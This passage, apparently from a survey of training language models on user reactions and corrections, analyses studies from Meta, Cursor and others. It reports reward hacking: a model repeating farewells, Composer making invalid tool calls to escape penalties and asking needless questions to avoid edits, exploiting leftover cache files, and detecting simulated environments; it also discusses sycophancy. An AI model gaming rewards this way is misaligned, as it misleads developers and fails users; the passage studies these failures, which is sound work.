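The 28% gain is large enough to trust, but the 9.7% gain is much less certain. With a baseline of about 1,000 hearts per million messages, it amounts to 97 extra hearts, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1% to 19%. This calculation treats every message as independent, but one enthusiastic user can give dozens of hearts, so the true interval is probably wider and may well include zero.

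The paper reports that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Percentages of a reward score don't mean much, because adding the same constant to every score would change the percentages without changing which answers the reward model ranks higher. The formula that links scores to annotators' choices gives a better idea of the size, and by that measure the average fall was real but modest. The aggressive version's gap of 0.25 points means that an annotator would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52%.

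The versions trained on hearts were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their answers were about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

### Why the model learned to say goodbye

The aggressive version sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When users typed gibberish, it wished them a fantastic day and said goodbye, then did the same on the next two turns. This is reward hacking, scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure.

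The classifier had learned a real pattern in its training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. People often gave a heart as they were leaving, so it went to the assistant's farewell even if they were grateful for something it had written several messages earlier.

A farewell can help predict a heart whether it causes the heart or merely tends to come at the end of a good conversation. The distinction matters once a model trains on the prediction, because the model can say goodbye at any time but can't go back and make the conversation satisfying. Whenever one of its four candidate answers included a warm farewell, that answer was more likely to get the top score, so training made such answers more common. The drift penalty did little to prevent this, since a friendly goodbye is an ordinary thing for the starting model to write.

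Chai's conversation-length label would probably have had the opposite effect. Farewells come at the end of conversations, so the label would have marked them as bad messages, and a model trained on it might have learned to discourage people from leaving.

The farewells can explain little of the gain in hearts. If messages with "bye" attract hearts at twice the usual rate, an extra 2.1% of such messages would raise the overall rate by only about 2%. The other 26 points must have come from elsewhere, presumably from the warmer tone. The fall in the helpfulness score suggests that the warmer tone didn't make the assistant more useful.

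Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, because the moderate one did not repeat its goodbyes. The moderate version's lower weight on hearts made the problem less conspicuous but did not remove it. That version still said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline, and both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. The moderate version had a third of the aggressive version's weight on hearts and about a third of its gain, but more than 60% of its increase in farewells.

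The team suggests rewarding hearts only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score, instead of adding the two scores. In a sum, a high enough chance of a heart can make up for an unhelpful answer. The proposed rule would prevent this, so a goodbye would still earn the reward when the user is leaving, but not when they have just said hello. Meta left this for future work.

### Using reactions only to select examples

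Another team at Meta, which built AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, decided not to use reactions as a direct reward. In *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), it describes training classifiers to predict several reactions, including a thumbs-up and whether the user would send another message within ten minutes. The scores rose from one version of the model to the next, much as those of a reward model trained on annotators' choices did. But the team found four biases that reinforcement learning could exploit:

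- Users tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer and not to the clarifying question that made it possible, so the classifier favoured long answers over questions.
- Many thumbs came at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common. The team likens the result to the flattery that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the classifier could score well by recognising the activity.
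- The classifier relied too heavily on the user's mood earlier in the conversation, which the latest answer had not caused.

The last two are less dangerous if training only compares answers to the same prompt, because the activity and the earlier mood are then the same for every candidate. They still waste much of the classifier's capacity on things the model can't change. The first two directly affect the choice between candidates, and they match what happened with Meta's hearts.

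Annotators' preferences supplied the main reward. The team used the reaction scores only to help rank candidate answers when choosing examples for fine-tuning. This limits how far the model can exploit a faulty score, because it learns from a fixed set of selected answers and doesn't keep searching for higher-scoring ones.

The same kind of failure occurred with reward models trained on annotators' preferences. When two such models scored the twelfth version of the characters, the one trained on users' conversations rated it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but the one trained on internal testers' conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, usage among active users fell by 2.9%. The model had learned to give answers that one reward model overrated. The team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two reward models, as a warning.

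Another experiment showed that a habit can spread even when no reward model favours it. The team removed all emojis from answers before scoring them, so emojis could not affect the reward. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers attribute this to the model copying the style of earlier messages in the training conversations. A company that trains on conversations from its own product can thus reinforce its previous model's habits without rewarding them.

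### Cursor Tab

Reactions in code editors are more immediate than hearts. Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement, and the programmer accepts suggestions by pressing Tab. *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) reports the product's new name, but the training described here predates the change. By September 2025, Cursor Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day. Unwanted suggestions distract programmers, so the model has to learn when to suggest nothing.

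One option is to put a filter in front of the model. GitHub Copilot had used a small classifier that hid a suggestion if its score was below 15%. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain why Cursor instead trained the model to hold back by itself. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is

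0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns an average reward of 0.15, so the model should show it. One with a 10% chance earns −0.15, so the model should show nothing. The developer sets the threshold through the rewards, and the model never has to output a probability. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

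The training relies on the policy gradient theorem, which shows how to change a model's parameters to raise its average reward:

gradient of average reward = average of [reward × gradient of log π(a|s)]

Here s is the state of the programmer's code and a is the model's action, which may be to show nothing. The formula makes actions with positive rewards more likely and actions with negative rewards less likely. The formula holds only if the average is over the current model's actions, which is why Cursor wants on-policy data.

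Suppose a coding model keeps suggesting a comment above every function, and programmers keep rejecting it. One update makes these suggestions rare. The old log is still full of them, so training on it again would mostly target a habit that has nearly disappeared. The log also has no reactions to what the updated model suggests instead. Developers can partly correct for this by giving more weight to old actions that the new model would still take, but the correction becomes less reliable the more the two models differ. For each training step, Cursor instead released the updated model to users and collected their reactions, which took 1.5 to 2 hours.

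The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both are relative changes for the same amount of programming, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if the old model made 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30, the new model would make 79 and they would still accept about 30, so rejections would fall from 70 to about 49. So the model mostly learned to leave out suggestions that programmers didn't want, which is useful but doesn't show that the suggestions themselves improved.

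When the model shows no suggestion, this log cannot record whether the programmer would have accepted one. If the model wrongly stops making a certain kind of suggestion, it also stops producing the data that could correct the mistake. The model's choices therefore need some randomness.

### Composer

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar system for Composer, its coding agent. Cursor had trained Composer mainly on simulated programming tasks, in which the model works on a copy of a project and automatic tests check the result. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that it is much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than to simulate the programmer. Training on real sessions removes the need to simulate either.

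Each cycle begins by collecting billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor's software turns users' responses into rewards, which the training algorithm uses to update the model's parameters. Cursor then runs tests, including its own benchmark, to check that the new version isn't clearly worse, and releases it to users if it passes. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data come from the version that is being trained. According to Jackson and colleagues, the signal is noisy enough to require large batches even with such recent data, and older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

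Cursor's posts don't directly compare fresh and old data, but two other companies offer some evidence. Nie and colleagues trained the same model twice, once on prompts from conversations with the latest version and once on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the fresher prompts led to 10.6% more use among active users. The model wrote new answers in both cases, so this result concerns the age of the conversations, not of the reactions. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests searches on the home page of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. Updating the model daily from users' clicks increased the click-through rate in a ten-day test, but the comparison model received no daily updates, so some of the gain may have come from extra training. Together, these results make Cursor's emphasis on fresh data plausible, but they don't show that five hours is better than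 a day.

Cursor reports three changes from an A/B test of Composer 1.5:

- the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often
- users sent a dissatisfied follow-up message 3.13% less often
- the delay before answers fell by 10.3%

The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error, and it doesn't specify how long an edit had to last. The shorter delay also makes the other two results harder to interpret. People are more patient with a fast product, so some of the fall in complaints may have come from speed. When Irvine and colleagues added one second of delay to Chai's chatbot, conversations became 3% shorter. Cursor also trains on reactions like kept edits and follow-up messages, so these measures would be expected to improve whether or not the code got better. Independent measures, such as the number of bugs found later, would be more convincing.

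Composer also learned two exploits during training. The first involved tool calls, the structured commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor had been discarding any example that contained an invalid tool call. On tasks where Composer was likely to fail, a genuine attempt usually received a negative reward, so it learned to make invalid calls, which removed the example from training. This may be because penalties made genuine attempts less likely, so invalid calls, which were not penalised, became relatively more common. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls in the data as negative examples.

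The second exploit was to ask needless questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it could not be penalised for code it didn't write. Composer therefore learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. This is sometimes right, but the reward did not discourage asking too many questions, so the share of responses with edits kept falling. Cursor's staff noticed this while monitoring the system and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate.

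Tab also gets zero reward for doing nothing, and there it works as intended, because programmers can keep typing if no suggestion appears. The same reward was wrong for the agent, because a user who has asked it to fix a bug needs the fix.

How often an assistant asks clarifying questions also depends on which of its actions are rewarded or penalised. After Meta trained an assistant on heart reactions, it asked half as many follow-up questions as before, because users gave hearts to closing messages. Composer asked too many questions because its training penalised edits. Neither change reflected how many questions users wanted.

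### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live use gives a model more to exploit, since every step between a user's reaction and the reward may contain a flaw. But they argue that cheating will be harder to get away with, because real users want their work done and will object if it isn't, whereas a simulated task just gives a cheating model a higher score. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

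That last point is true but doesn't help, because reward hacking occurs exactly when the reward fails to capture what users want. The rest of the argument depends on whether users' objections reach the reward, and in Composer's two exploits they did not reach it in time. Users must have seen the broken tool calls fail, but Cursor's software had thrown those examples away. The needless questions probably annoyed some users, but their annoyance did not outweigh the benefit of avoiding risky edits. Staff discovered the second exploit by watching the rate of edits. The post doesn't explain how they discovered the first.

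Monitoring has exposed cheating in simulated training as well as in training on real users. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a project. In one case, the model used a leftover cache file to work out what a deleted function had looked like. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, to reconstruct the programming interface of third-party software. Cursor caught both with AI tools that monitor the agent's work.

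There is better support for the narrower claim that training on real sessions is less likely to teach a model to exploit flaws in a simulation. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano reports that the model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment, and then tries tricks that earn a higher reward there. Such tricks depend on flaws like a forgotten cache file, and would do little to satisfy someone with a real bug to fix.

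Frequent updates may also help with exploits that come from an outdated classifier. Meta's assistant learned to say goodbye using a classifier that was based on hearts given to earlier versions and stayed the same during training. If Meta had kept collecting reactions to the new version, it would probably have found that users don't give hearts to a farewell sent in reply to "hello", and the label for such messages would have changed. But the cheerful tone earned more hearts from real users, so fresh data would have reinforced it even as the helpfulness score fell.

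Users can only penalise what they notice before the reward is recorded. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which is long enough to discover that a program crashes but often too short to discover a security hole. Users in Baumann and colleagues' vibe-coding sessions kept code with security holes, so a reward based on kept edits could be less likely to penalise these faults than a simulated task that includes a security scan.

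Cursor expects agents to work for longer before they report back, so users will judge finished work instead of single edits. A user who sees the whole result may find faults that were invisible in any one edit. But a single verdict on several hours of work will make credit assignment harder.

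## Training on what users write back

A developer can learn more from a written correction than from a vote, because the user can say what was wrong and often how to fix it. But reinforcement learning requires a numerical reward, which written criticism doesn't provide.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) measured how much the extra detail helps. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 model to hard questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, and had another model plant an error in each, for example by reversing a condition in code. Two models then tried to repair the answers, with or without a short simulated message from a user. The table shows how many percentage points the message added to the share of answers they repaired.

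| The message contains | Invented example | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B (a much smaller model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the answer is wrong | "Nope, wrong." | +3 | +10 |
| What is wrong | "Your if statement is off." | +6 | +17 |
| How to fix it | "That should be 'greater than'." | +9 | +32 |

A bare complaint conveys about as much as a thumbs-down, and it was worth roughly a third of a full correction. Corrections from real users are probably worth less than these model-written ones, because the model had planted the errors itself and could identify them exactly.

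The two models had the user's message in their context when they revised. The benefit ends with the conversation unless the developer updates the model's parameters so that it gives the better answer the first time. The developer can train the model on another model's rewrite of the failed answer, train a reward model on the satisfaction that users' messages imply, or use each message to score the original answer token by token.

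### Rewriting the failed answer

Suppose a user asks for a plot, gets one, and then asks for a label on the y-axis. Another model can redraw the plot with the label, and the developer can fine-tune the original model to answer the first request with the labelled plot. The developer can also pair the two plots and mark the new one as better. Peng and colleagues list *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) among the projects that build such pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

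Liu and colleagues tested the simpler approach, fine-tuning on the new answers alone. They used GPT-4o-mini to write new answers to prompts from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, with 20,000 conversations in each training set. For the rewrites, GPT-4o-mini saw the prompt, the old answer and the user's complaint. For comparison, it also answered prompts from scratch, seeing neither the old answer nor the complaint. The team then fine-tuned two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, and GPT-4 graded them on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, each with a follow-up. WildBench's questions come from real users and are more than five times as long on average. These are the results for WildChat:

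| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Rewrites based on the complaints | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Across both logs, training on the rewrites gave the best MT-Bench score in three of four comparisons, but the worst WildBench score of the three training sets in all four. Vicuna scored lower on WildBench after this training than before it. Much of the improvement did not come from the complaints. Mistral's scores rose steeply after training on any answers from GPT-4o-mini, a much stronger model, including its answers to random prompts.

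Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's long prompts already specify what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows the prompts less closely. This is plausible, since training on the redrawn plot carries the same risk as training on the flights to Costa Rica. But the old answers could also explain the result, because GPT-4o-mini was rewriting a weaker model's answers and may have kept some of their faults. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the value of the user's complaint.

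The team also trained the models only on whether each reaction was positive or negative, using KTO, which makes praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely. Vicuna's MT-Bench score hardly changed, and its WildBench score fell with both logs. Mistral improved, but less than with the rewrites. So on short questions, the content of complaints helped more than the positive or negative label alone, though some of this advantage came from GPT-4o-mini's better writing.

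### A reward model based on follow-up messages

A rewrite trains the model on one prompt, but a reward model can score answers to prompts that no user has complained about. Peng and colleagues trained one, called WildReward, on 186,000 answers from WildChat. A language model sorted the user's reply to each answer into one of five levels of satisfaction. The team discarded the neutral level and numbered the others 1 (rejection), 2 (correction), 3 (engaged follow-up) and 4 (explicit satisfaction).

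Meta's classifier for hearts predicted a single yes or no. WildReward estimates three probabilities for each answer: that its label is above 1 (p₁), above 2 (p₂) and above 3 (p₃). Training minimises the same cross-entropy loss as before, summed over the three questions:

loss = −Σₖ [sₖ log pₖ + (1 − sₖ) log(1 − pₖ)], for k = 1, 2, 3

where sₖ is 1 if the true label is above k and 0 otherwise. The reward is then

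R = 1 + p₁ + p₂ + p₃

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6, between a correction and an engaged follow-up. This is the average label under the model's predicted probabilities. The method needs no pairs of answers, and it can use messages from the many people who never vote. But it discards the content of a correction, so "Cut it to 100 words" and "You have the wrong date" are both labelled 2.

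On RewardBench, a common test of reward models, the larger version of WildReward picked the better answer 86.0% of the time, well below the best model's 95.1%. But it outscored all eight established reward models on the hardest part of another test, where style or length favours the wrong answer, with 69.7% against 62.8% for the best of them. Peng and colleagues think this is because real users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. They also found that reward models trained on the same number of examples were better when the examples came from ten times as many users.

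The team then used WildReward to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, with DPO on 20,000 prompts. The current version of the model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the answers with the highest and lowest rewards formed a training pair. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. When the original model wrote all the answers before training began, the average reached 58.6. This is further evidence that fresh data helps, although the second method also had only four answers per prompt to choose from.

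A few misleading complaints can have a large effect on a reward model. The team found 572 cases, 0.3% of the data, in which a user had objected to a justified refusal, and corrected the labels. When it trained the smaller version of WildReward without these corrections, the model mostly favoured answering, whatever the request. Its accuracy at preferring a justified refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, while its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a harmless request rose from 72.0% to 97.0%.

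### Hindsight self-distillation

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) found a way to train on the content of a user's message without rewriting the answer or training a reward model. A model can often improve its answer after reading the user's complaint, and their method relies on this.

The model first answers in the ordinary way, and the user replies. The same model then reads the conversation again, but this time the prompt also includes the user's reply, introduced as a future message that should guide the answer. The model doesn't write anything new at this point. It goes through its old answer and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token with the reply in view, and how likely without it. The training signal for each token is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

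Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)]

Here x is the conversation up to the answer, o is the user's next message, yᵢ is the answer's i-th token, and y₍<ᵢ₎ is the sequence of tokens before it. Aᵢ is positive if o makes the token more likely and negative if o makes it less likely. Training then applies a policy gradient, as in Cursor Tab, with Aᵢ as the reward for each token.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user replies "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation.

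| Token | Probability without the reply | Probability with the reply | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.66 | +0.10 |
| , | 0.80 | 0.04 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.70 | 0.35 | −0.69 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| wet | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The user didn't dispute the "YES", so its probability barely changes. The answer goes wrong at the comma, which gets by far the largest penalty. Later tokens are penalised less because the model scores each one given the tokens before it. After "YES, water is", even a model given the complaint would probably continue with "wet". Training makes the comma less likely and the alternatives, such as ending the answer after "YES", more likely. A thumbs-down on the whole answer would have penalised the "YES" too.

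The same calculation can be seen as distillation, which usually means training a small model to imitate a larger one. Here the teacher and the student are the same model, but only the teacher is given the user's reply. Training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's, so the model behaves more as it would if the user's objection were already in its input.

Messages that aren't feedback have little effect. In another example, a user asked for an email to a colleague and then for the answer to 27 × 4. The second request was unrelated to the email, and the log-ratios were close to zero throughout. A developer can therefore use the method without first separating feedback from other messages.

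The method depends on how the model interprets the reply. "I said YES or NO only" is most likely to follow an answer that was too long. If the model treated the reply as a clue to what the assistant had written, it would raise the probability of the long answer. The instruction to use the message as guidance is meant to prevent this. Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue mathematically that, on average, the log-ratio for a whole answer equals the user's unobserved reward minus a normalising term. But they assume that the model gives higher probability to answers that make the reply more likely, which is the same interpretation that would reinforce a bad answer. They call their assumptions idealised, and their experiments are better evidence than this argument that the method works.

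For the main experiment, the team used WildFeedback, a selection of about 20,000 feedback-rich WildChat conversations. In around 6,000 of them, the user sent only one message. The other 14,000 yielded about 50,000 interactions, each consisting of the conversation so far, an answer and the user's next message. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the data were off-policy for the models being trained. The team calculated how likely these models were to produce the same answers, but could not correct for the mismatch without the original token probabilities.

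The table gives scores before and after training. A judge model grades answers on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, software checks whether answers follow the exact instructions in IFEval, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
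| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, fine-tuned | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Nearly all the scores improved, but only Qwen3-4B's gain of 8.2 points on AlpacaEval is large. Qwen3-8B's gain on IFEval amounts to about six of the 541 prompts and could be chance. Qwen3-4B's fall on the hard prompts, which are mostly mathematics and coding, is of a similar size and could be chance too. Kleine Buening and colleagues suspect that smaller models are worse at working out what a follow-up message implies about the answer.

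Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on the logged answers lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the gains didn't come from imitating GPT-4. The selection of conversations did matter. With a random sample of WildChat of the same size, Qwen3-8B gained only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and 0.6 on IFEval, and lost 0.6 on the hard prompts.

In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) independently tested the method on MemoryBench, which measures how well models learn from simulated users' feedback. The average score rose from 49.2 to 49.6 with Qwen3-8B and fell from 49.8 to 48.7 with Mistral's Ministral3-14B. So the method's benefits depend heavily on the model and the data.

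### Do corrections help, and can AI judges tell?

Before training any models, Liu and colleagues had a reward model compare GPT-4o-mini's rewrites with its from-scratch answers to the same prompts. Given only the original prompt, the reward model scored the rewrite higher in 19% of cases from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 9% from WildChat, as would be expected if users' complaints added new requirements. When it was also given the complaint, those rates rose to only 48% and 44%. These results and the WildBench scores led the team to call feedback a noisy learning signal.

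Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that the signal is good but the evaluation is flawed. They collected 1,000 real complaints, excluding any that a model judged irrelevant to other people with the same question. Two models then revised the criticised answers, with and without the complaint. Both revisions start from the same answer, so this is a fairer comparison than the one between rewrites and answers written from scratch.

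A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read each complaint and checked whether the revision had dealt with it. Gemini 3 Flash's revisions did so in 89% of cases when it was given the complaint and 70% when it wasn't. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% and 26%. But when Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint, it more often preferred the one written without the complaint.

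The key evidence comes from cases where only the revision written with feedback fixed the problem. The judge preferred that revision in only 34% of the 215 such cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% of the 274 for Qwen3-8B.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues think that a model that can't find a fault on its own will often miss it when judging answers too. They tested this on the answers with planted errors by having Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B, where only one revision had removed the error. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 88% of the time when it could repair the error unaided, but 72% when it had needed feedback. Style also seems to distract judges, since revisions made without feedback more often just polished the tone or layout.

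Developers can already buy cheap ratings from AI models, so corrections from users would be much more valuable if they revealed faults that those models can't detect.

However, the results on real complaints are weaker evidence than they appear. Checking whether a revision dealt with the complaint favours the version whose writer had read the complaint. This is fair for planted errors, because the message describes a real fault, but a real complaint can be wrong, and the check still rewards a revision for following it.

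The check was also unreliable on real complaints. When people reviewed a sample of its verdicts, agreement was high for planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but not far above chance for real complaints (0.24). Many of the cases labeled decisive may therefore have been mislabeled. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, the judge preferred the version written with feedback in 33% of all real cases and 34% of the decisive ones. This pattern could mean that the judge can't detect the fixes, or that the labels have little to do with which answer is better.

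The planted errors give more convincing evidence that AI judges miss real corrections, mostly when the fault is hard for them to find. The judge preferred the version with feedback in 27% of all Gemini 3 Flash's revisions and 55% of the decisive ones, so it missed nearly half of the fixes in the decisive cases. Those cases involved the subtlest errors, which Gemini 3 Flash had failed to repair without feedback. The judge did much better on Qwen3-8B's decisive cases, where it preferred the version with feedback 81% of the time.

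This doesn't fully answer Liu and colleagues. Their reward model was given the complaint and still didn't score the rewrites higher, though it was an older and weaker judge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also didn't train any models. They expect their findings to hold for training, but a correction can help repair one answer without improving answers to new questions.

If AI judges favor style, as these findings suggest, some of Qwen3-4B's 8.2-point gain on AlpacaEval from hindsight self-distillation may come from changes in style. The same model gained 1.3 points on IFEval, where software checks the answers.

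### General corrections and personal preferences

In a heatmap by Kleine Buening and colleagues, the words "Hey", "Quick" and "Just" get large penalties after a user asks for a more formal version of an email. This is useful if the model serves only that user, but if it serves everybody, the next person who wants a friendly note to a colleague may get a stiffer one.

Li and colleagues propose a test for telling general corrections from preferences like this one. They ask whether every answer that would fully satisfy the original request must have the property the user is asking for.

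Suppose a user asks for a 100-word summary of a contract, gets 300 words, and writes, "That's too long. Could you compare it to renting a flat? And write me a poem." Shortening the summary is a fix, because every valid summary must be about 100 words. Adding the comparison is a refinement, because a valid summary may include it but doesn't have to. The poem is a separate request that doesn't affect how the summary should be written. A single label would mix all three, so the method first splits the message into parts.

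Qwen3-8B sorted 15,000 pieces of real feedback from Peng and colleagues' data, and classed 19% of the parts as fixes, 43% as refinements and 38% as unusable. Fixes made up about 31% of the usable parts. This is lower than the 48% of complaints in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' data that applied to any user, but the studies used different data and definitions, and both relied on a model to sort the feedback. In both studies, most of the usable feedback was not a reason to change the model's answers for everyone.

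Li and colleagues train two small sets of extra parameters on top of an unchanged model. The first, the generalist, is trained only on fixes, using hindsight self-distillation with an added penalty for drifting from the original model. The second, the specialist, takes the request and the generalist's answer as input and either leaves the answer alone or outputs a suggested refinement for the generalist to add. With Ministral3-14B and real feedback, the IFEval score rose from 65.9% to 69.7% and the AlpacaEval score from 63.8% to 66.4%. The specialist accounted for most of both gains, although it changed fewer than one answer in seven.

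When the team sent fixes and refinements through the generalist together, IFEval fell to 67.6% and AlpacaEval to 64.6%, so separating them helps. Also training the specialist on examples where the answer should be left alone matters even more. Without those examples, IFEval fell to 57.6%, well below the original model's score. Complaint logs contain few of them because satisfied users seldom write.

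The gains were larger on MemoryBench, where Qwen3-8B rose from 49.2 to 55.9, but the users in MemoryBench are simulated and give unusually good feedback. An AI annotator found fully usable feedback in 97% of the MemoryBench tasks and in only 50% of the tasks with real users. Results from simulated users therefore probably overstate the gains available from a product's log.

The test also misses preferences that are optional but nearly universal. If nine in ten people who get a 600-word answer to a simple question ask for a shorter one, the model should give shorter answers by default, even though the long answer was valid. A developer can't learn this from one message and has to count how many users make the same request.

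The specialist isn't told who is asking, so it too learns which refinements tend to suit which requests, rather than what a particular person likes. To capture personal preferences, a developer could train a separate copy of the model for each user. Kleine Buening and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-4B and a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries for beginners. The trained copy beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 messages, and in over 95% after 200. When the user's taste reversed after 250 messages, the copy soon adapted.

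The trained copy did at least as well as a model whose prompt fully described the user's taste. However, one model, Qwen3-8B, both played the user and judged the results, and it was told to ignore factual accuracy when judging. The experiment shows that the method quickly picks up a consistent taste, but not that a real person would get better answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that users could gradually steer such a copy towards unsafe behaviour, because the method cannot distinguish a harmful request from a reasonable one.

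Some messages shouldn't be used for training, even if they sound approving. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, that shopped for simulated customers by day. Each night it trained on the attempts that a separate classifier judged successful based on the customers' reactions. An early version of the classifier mistook polite thanks for approval. It gave the top score to an attempt in which the model bought nothing and the customer thanked it for trying and left. In three of five runs, the model trained on one to three such failures on the first night, and its performance collapsed.

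A later version first checked whether the user's message gave a clear verdict on the result. After two weeks, four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 out of 100, close to the model's score of 63 when trained on true outcomes. But the stricter classifier accepted few examples, and by day 60 those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22. Across 97 two-week runs, final scores tended to be lower when failures made up a larger share of the accepted examples (a strong correlation, −0.81).

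These collapses are partly due to the experiment's small size. Each model was tiny and learned from a handful of examples a night, so one misclassified message could do a lot of damage. A company with millions of users would not have that problem. But Kongsilp also ran a customer-service simulation in which customers could not see whether the model had changed their booking. Although the classifier classified their reactions correctly, 80% of the examples it accepted were failures, because the customers had sincerely thanked the model for work it had not done.

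## When users approve of answers that do not serve them

A thumbs-up, like the thanks from Kongsilp's simulated customers, is evidence only that the user liked the answer. A developer who trains on votes hopes it also means that the answer was correct, that it helped the user do what they were trying to do, and that the user would still endorse it later, knowing how things turned out. All four are usually true together, or votes would be useless. But any one of them can be true when another is false, as in these invented cases.

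| What comes apart | Case |
|---|---|
| Liked, but not correct | A man has always believed that antibiotics cure colds. The assistant agrees with him. |
| Liked, but no help | A novelist asks about a weak first chapter. The assistant calls it brilliant, so she sends it out unrevised and every agent turns it down. |
| Endorsed later, but not liked | An angry employee wants help with a threatening email to his manager. The assistant refuses and gets a thumbs-down. The next morning he is relieved that he sent nothing. |
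| Helpful, but not correct | The assistant gives the wrong reason for a router's failure, but its suggestion to restart the router works. |
| Correct, but not endorsed later | A patient asks for the survival rate of her illness, gets the right figure and later wishes she hadn't asked. |
| Helpful, but not endorsed later | A student passes a course with essays the assistant wrote, and regrets it when a job requires the skill. |

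The employee's thumbs-down penalises a justified refusal, even though he soon came to approve of it. Other refusals protect people other than the user. If a user wants the home address of a stranger he has argued with online, the assistant should refuse even if he never likes the refusal, benefits from it or endorses it.

### Frank answers and refusals

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured accuracy and approval for four versions of an assistant built on GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. Two were instructed to be sycophantic, one mildly and the other strongly. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. The fourth version had no special instructions.

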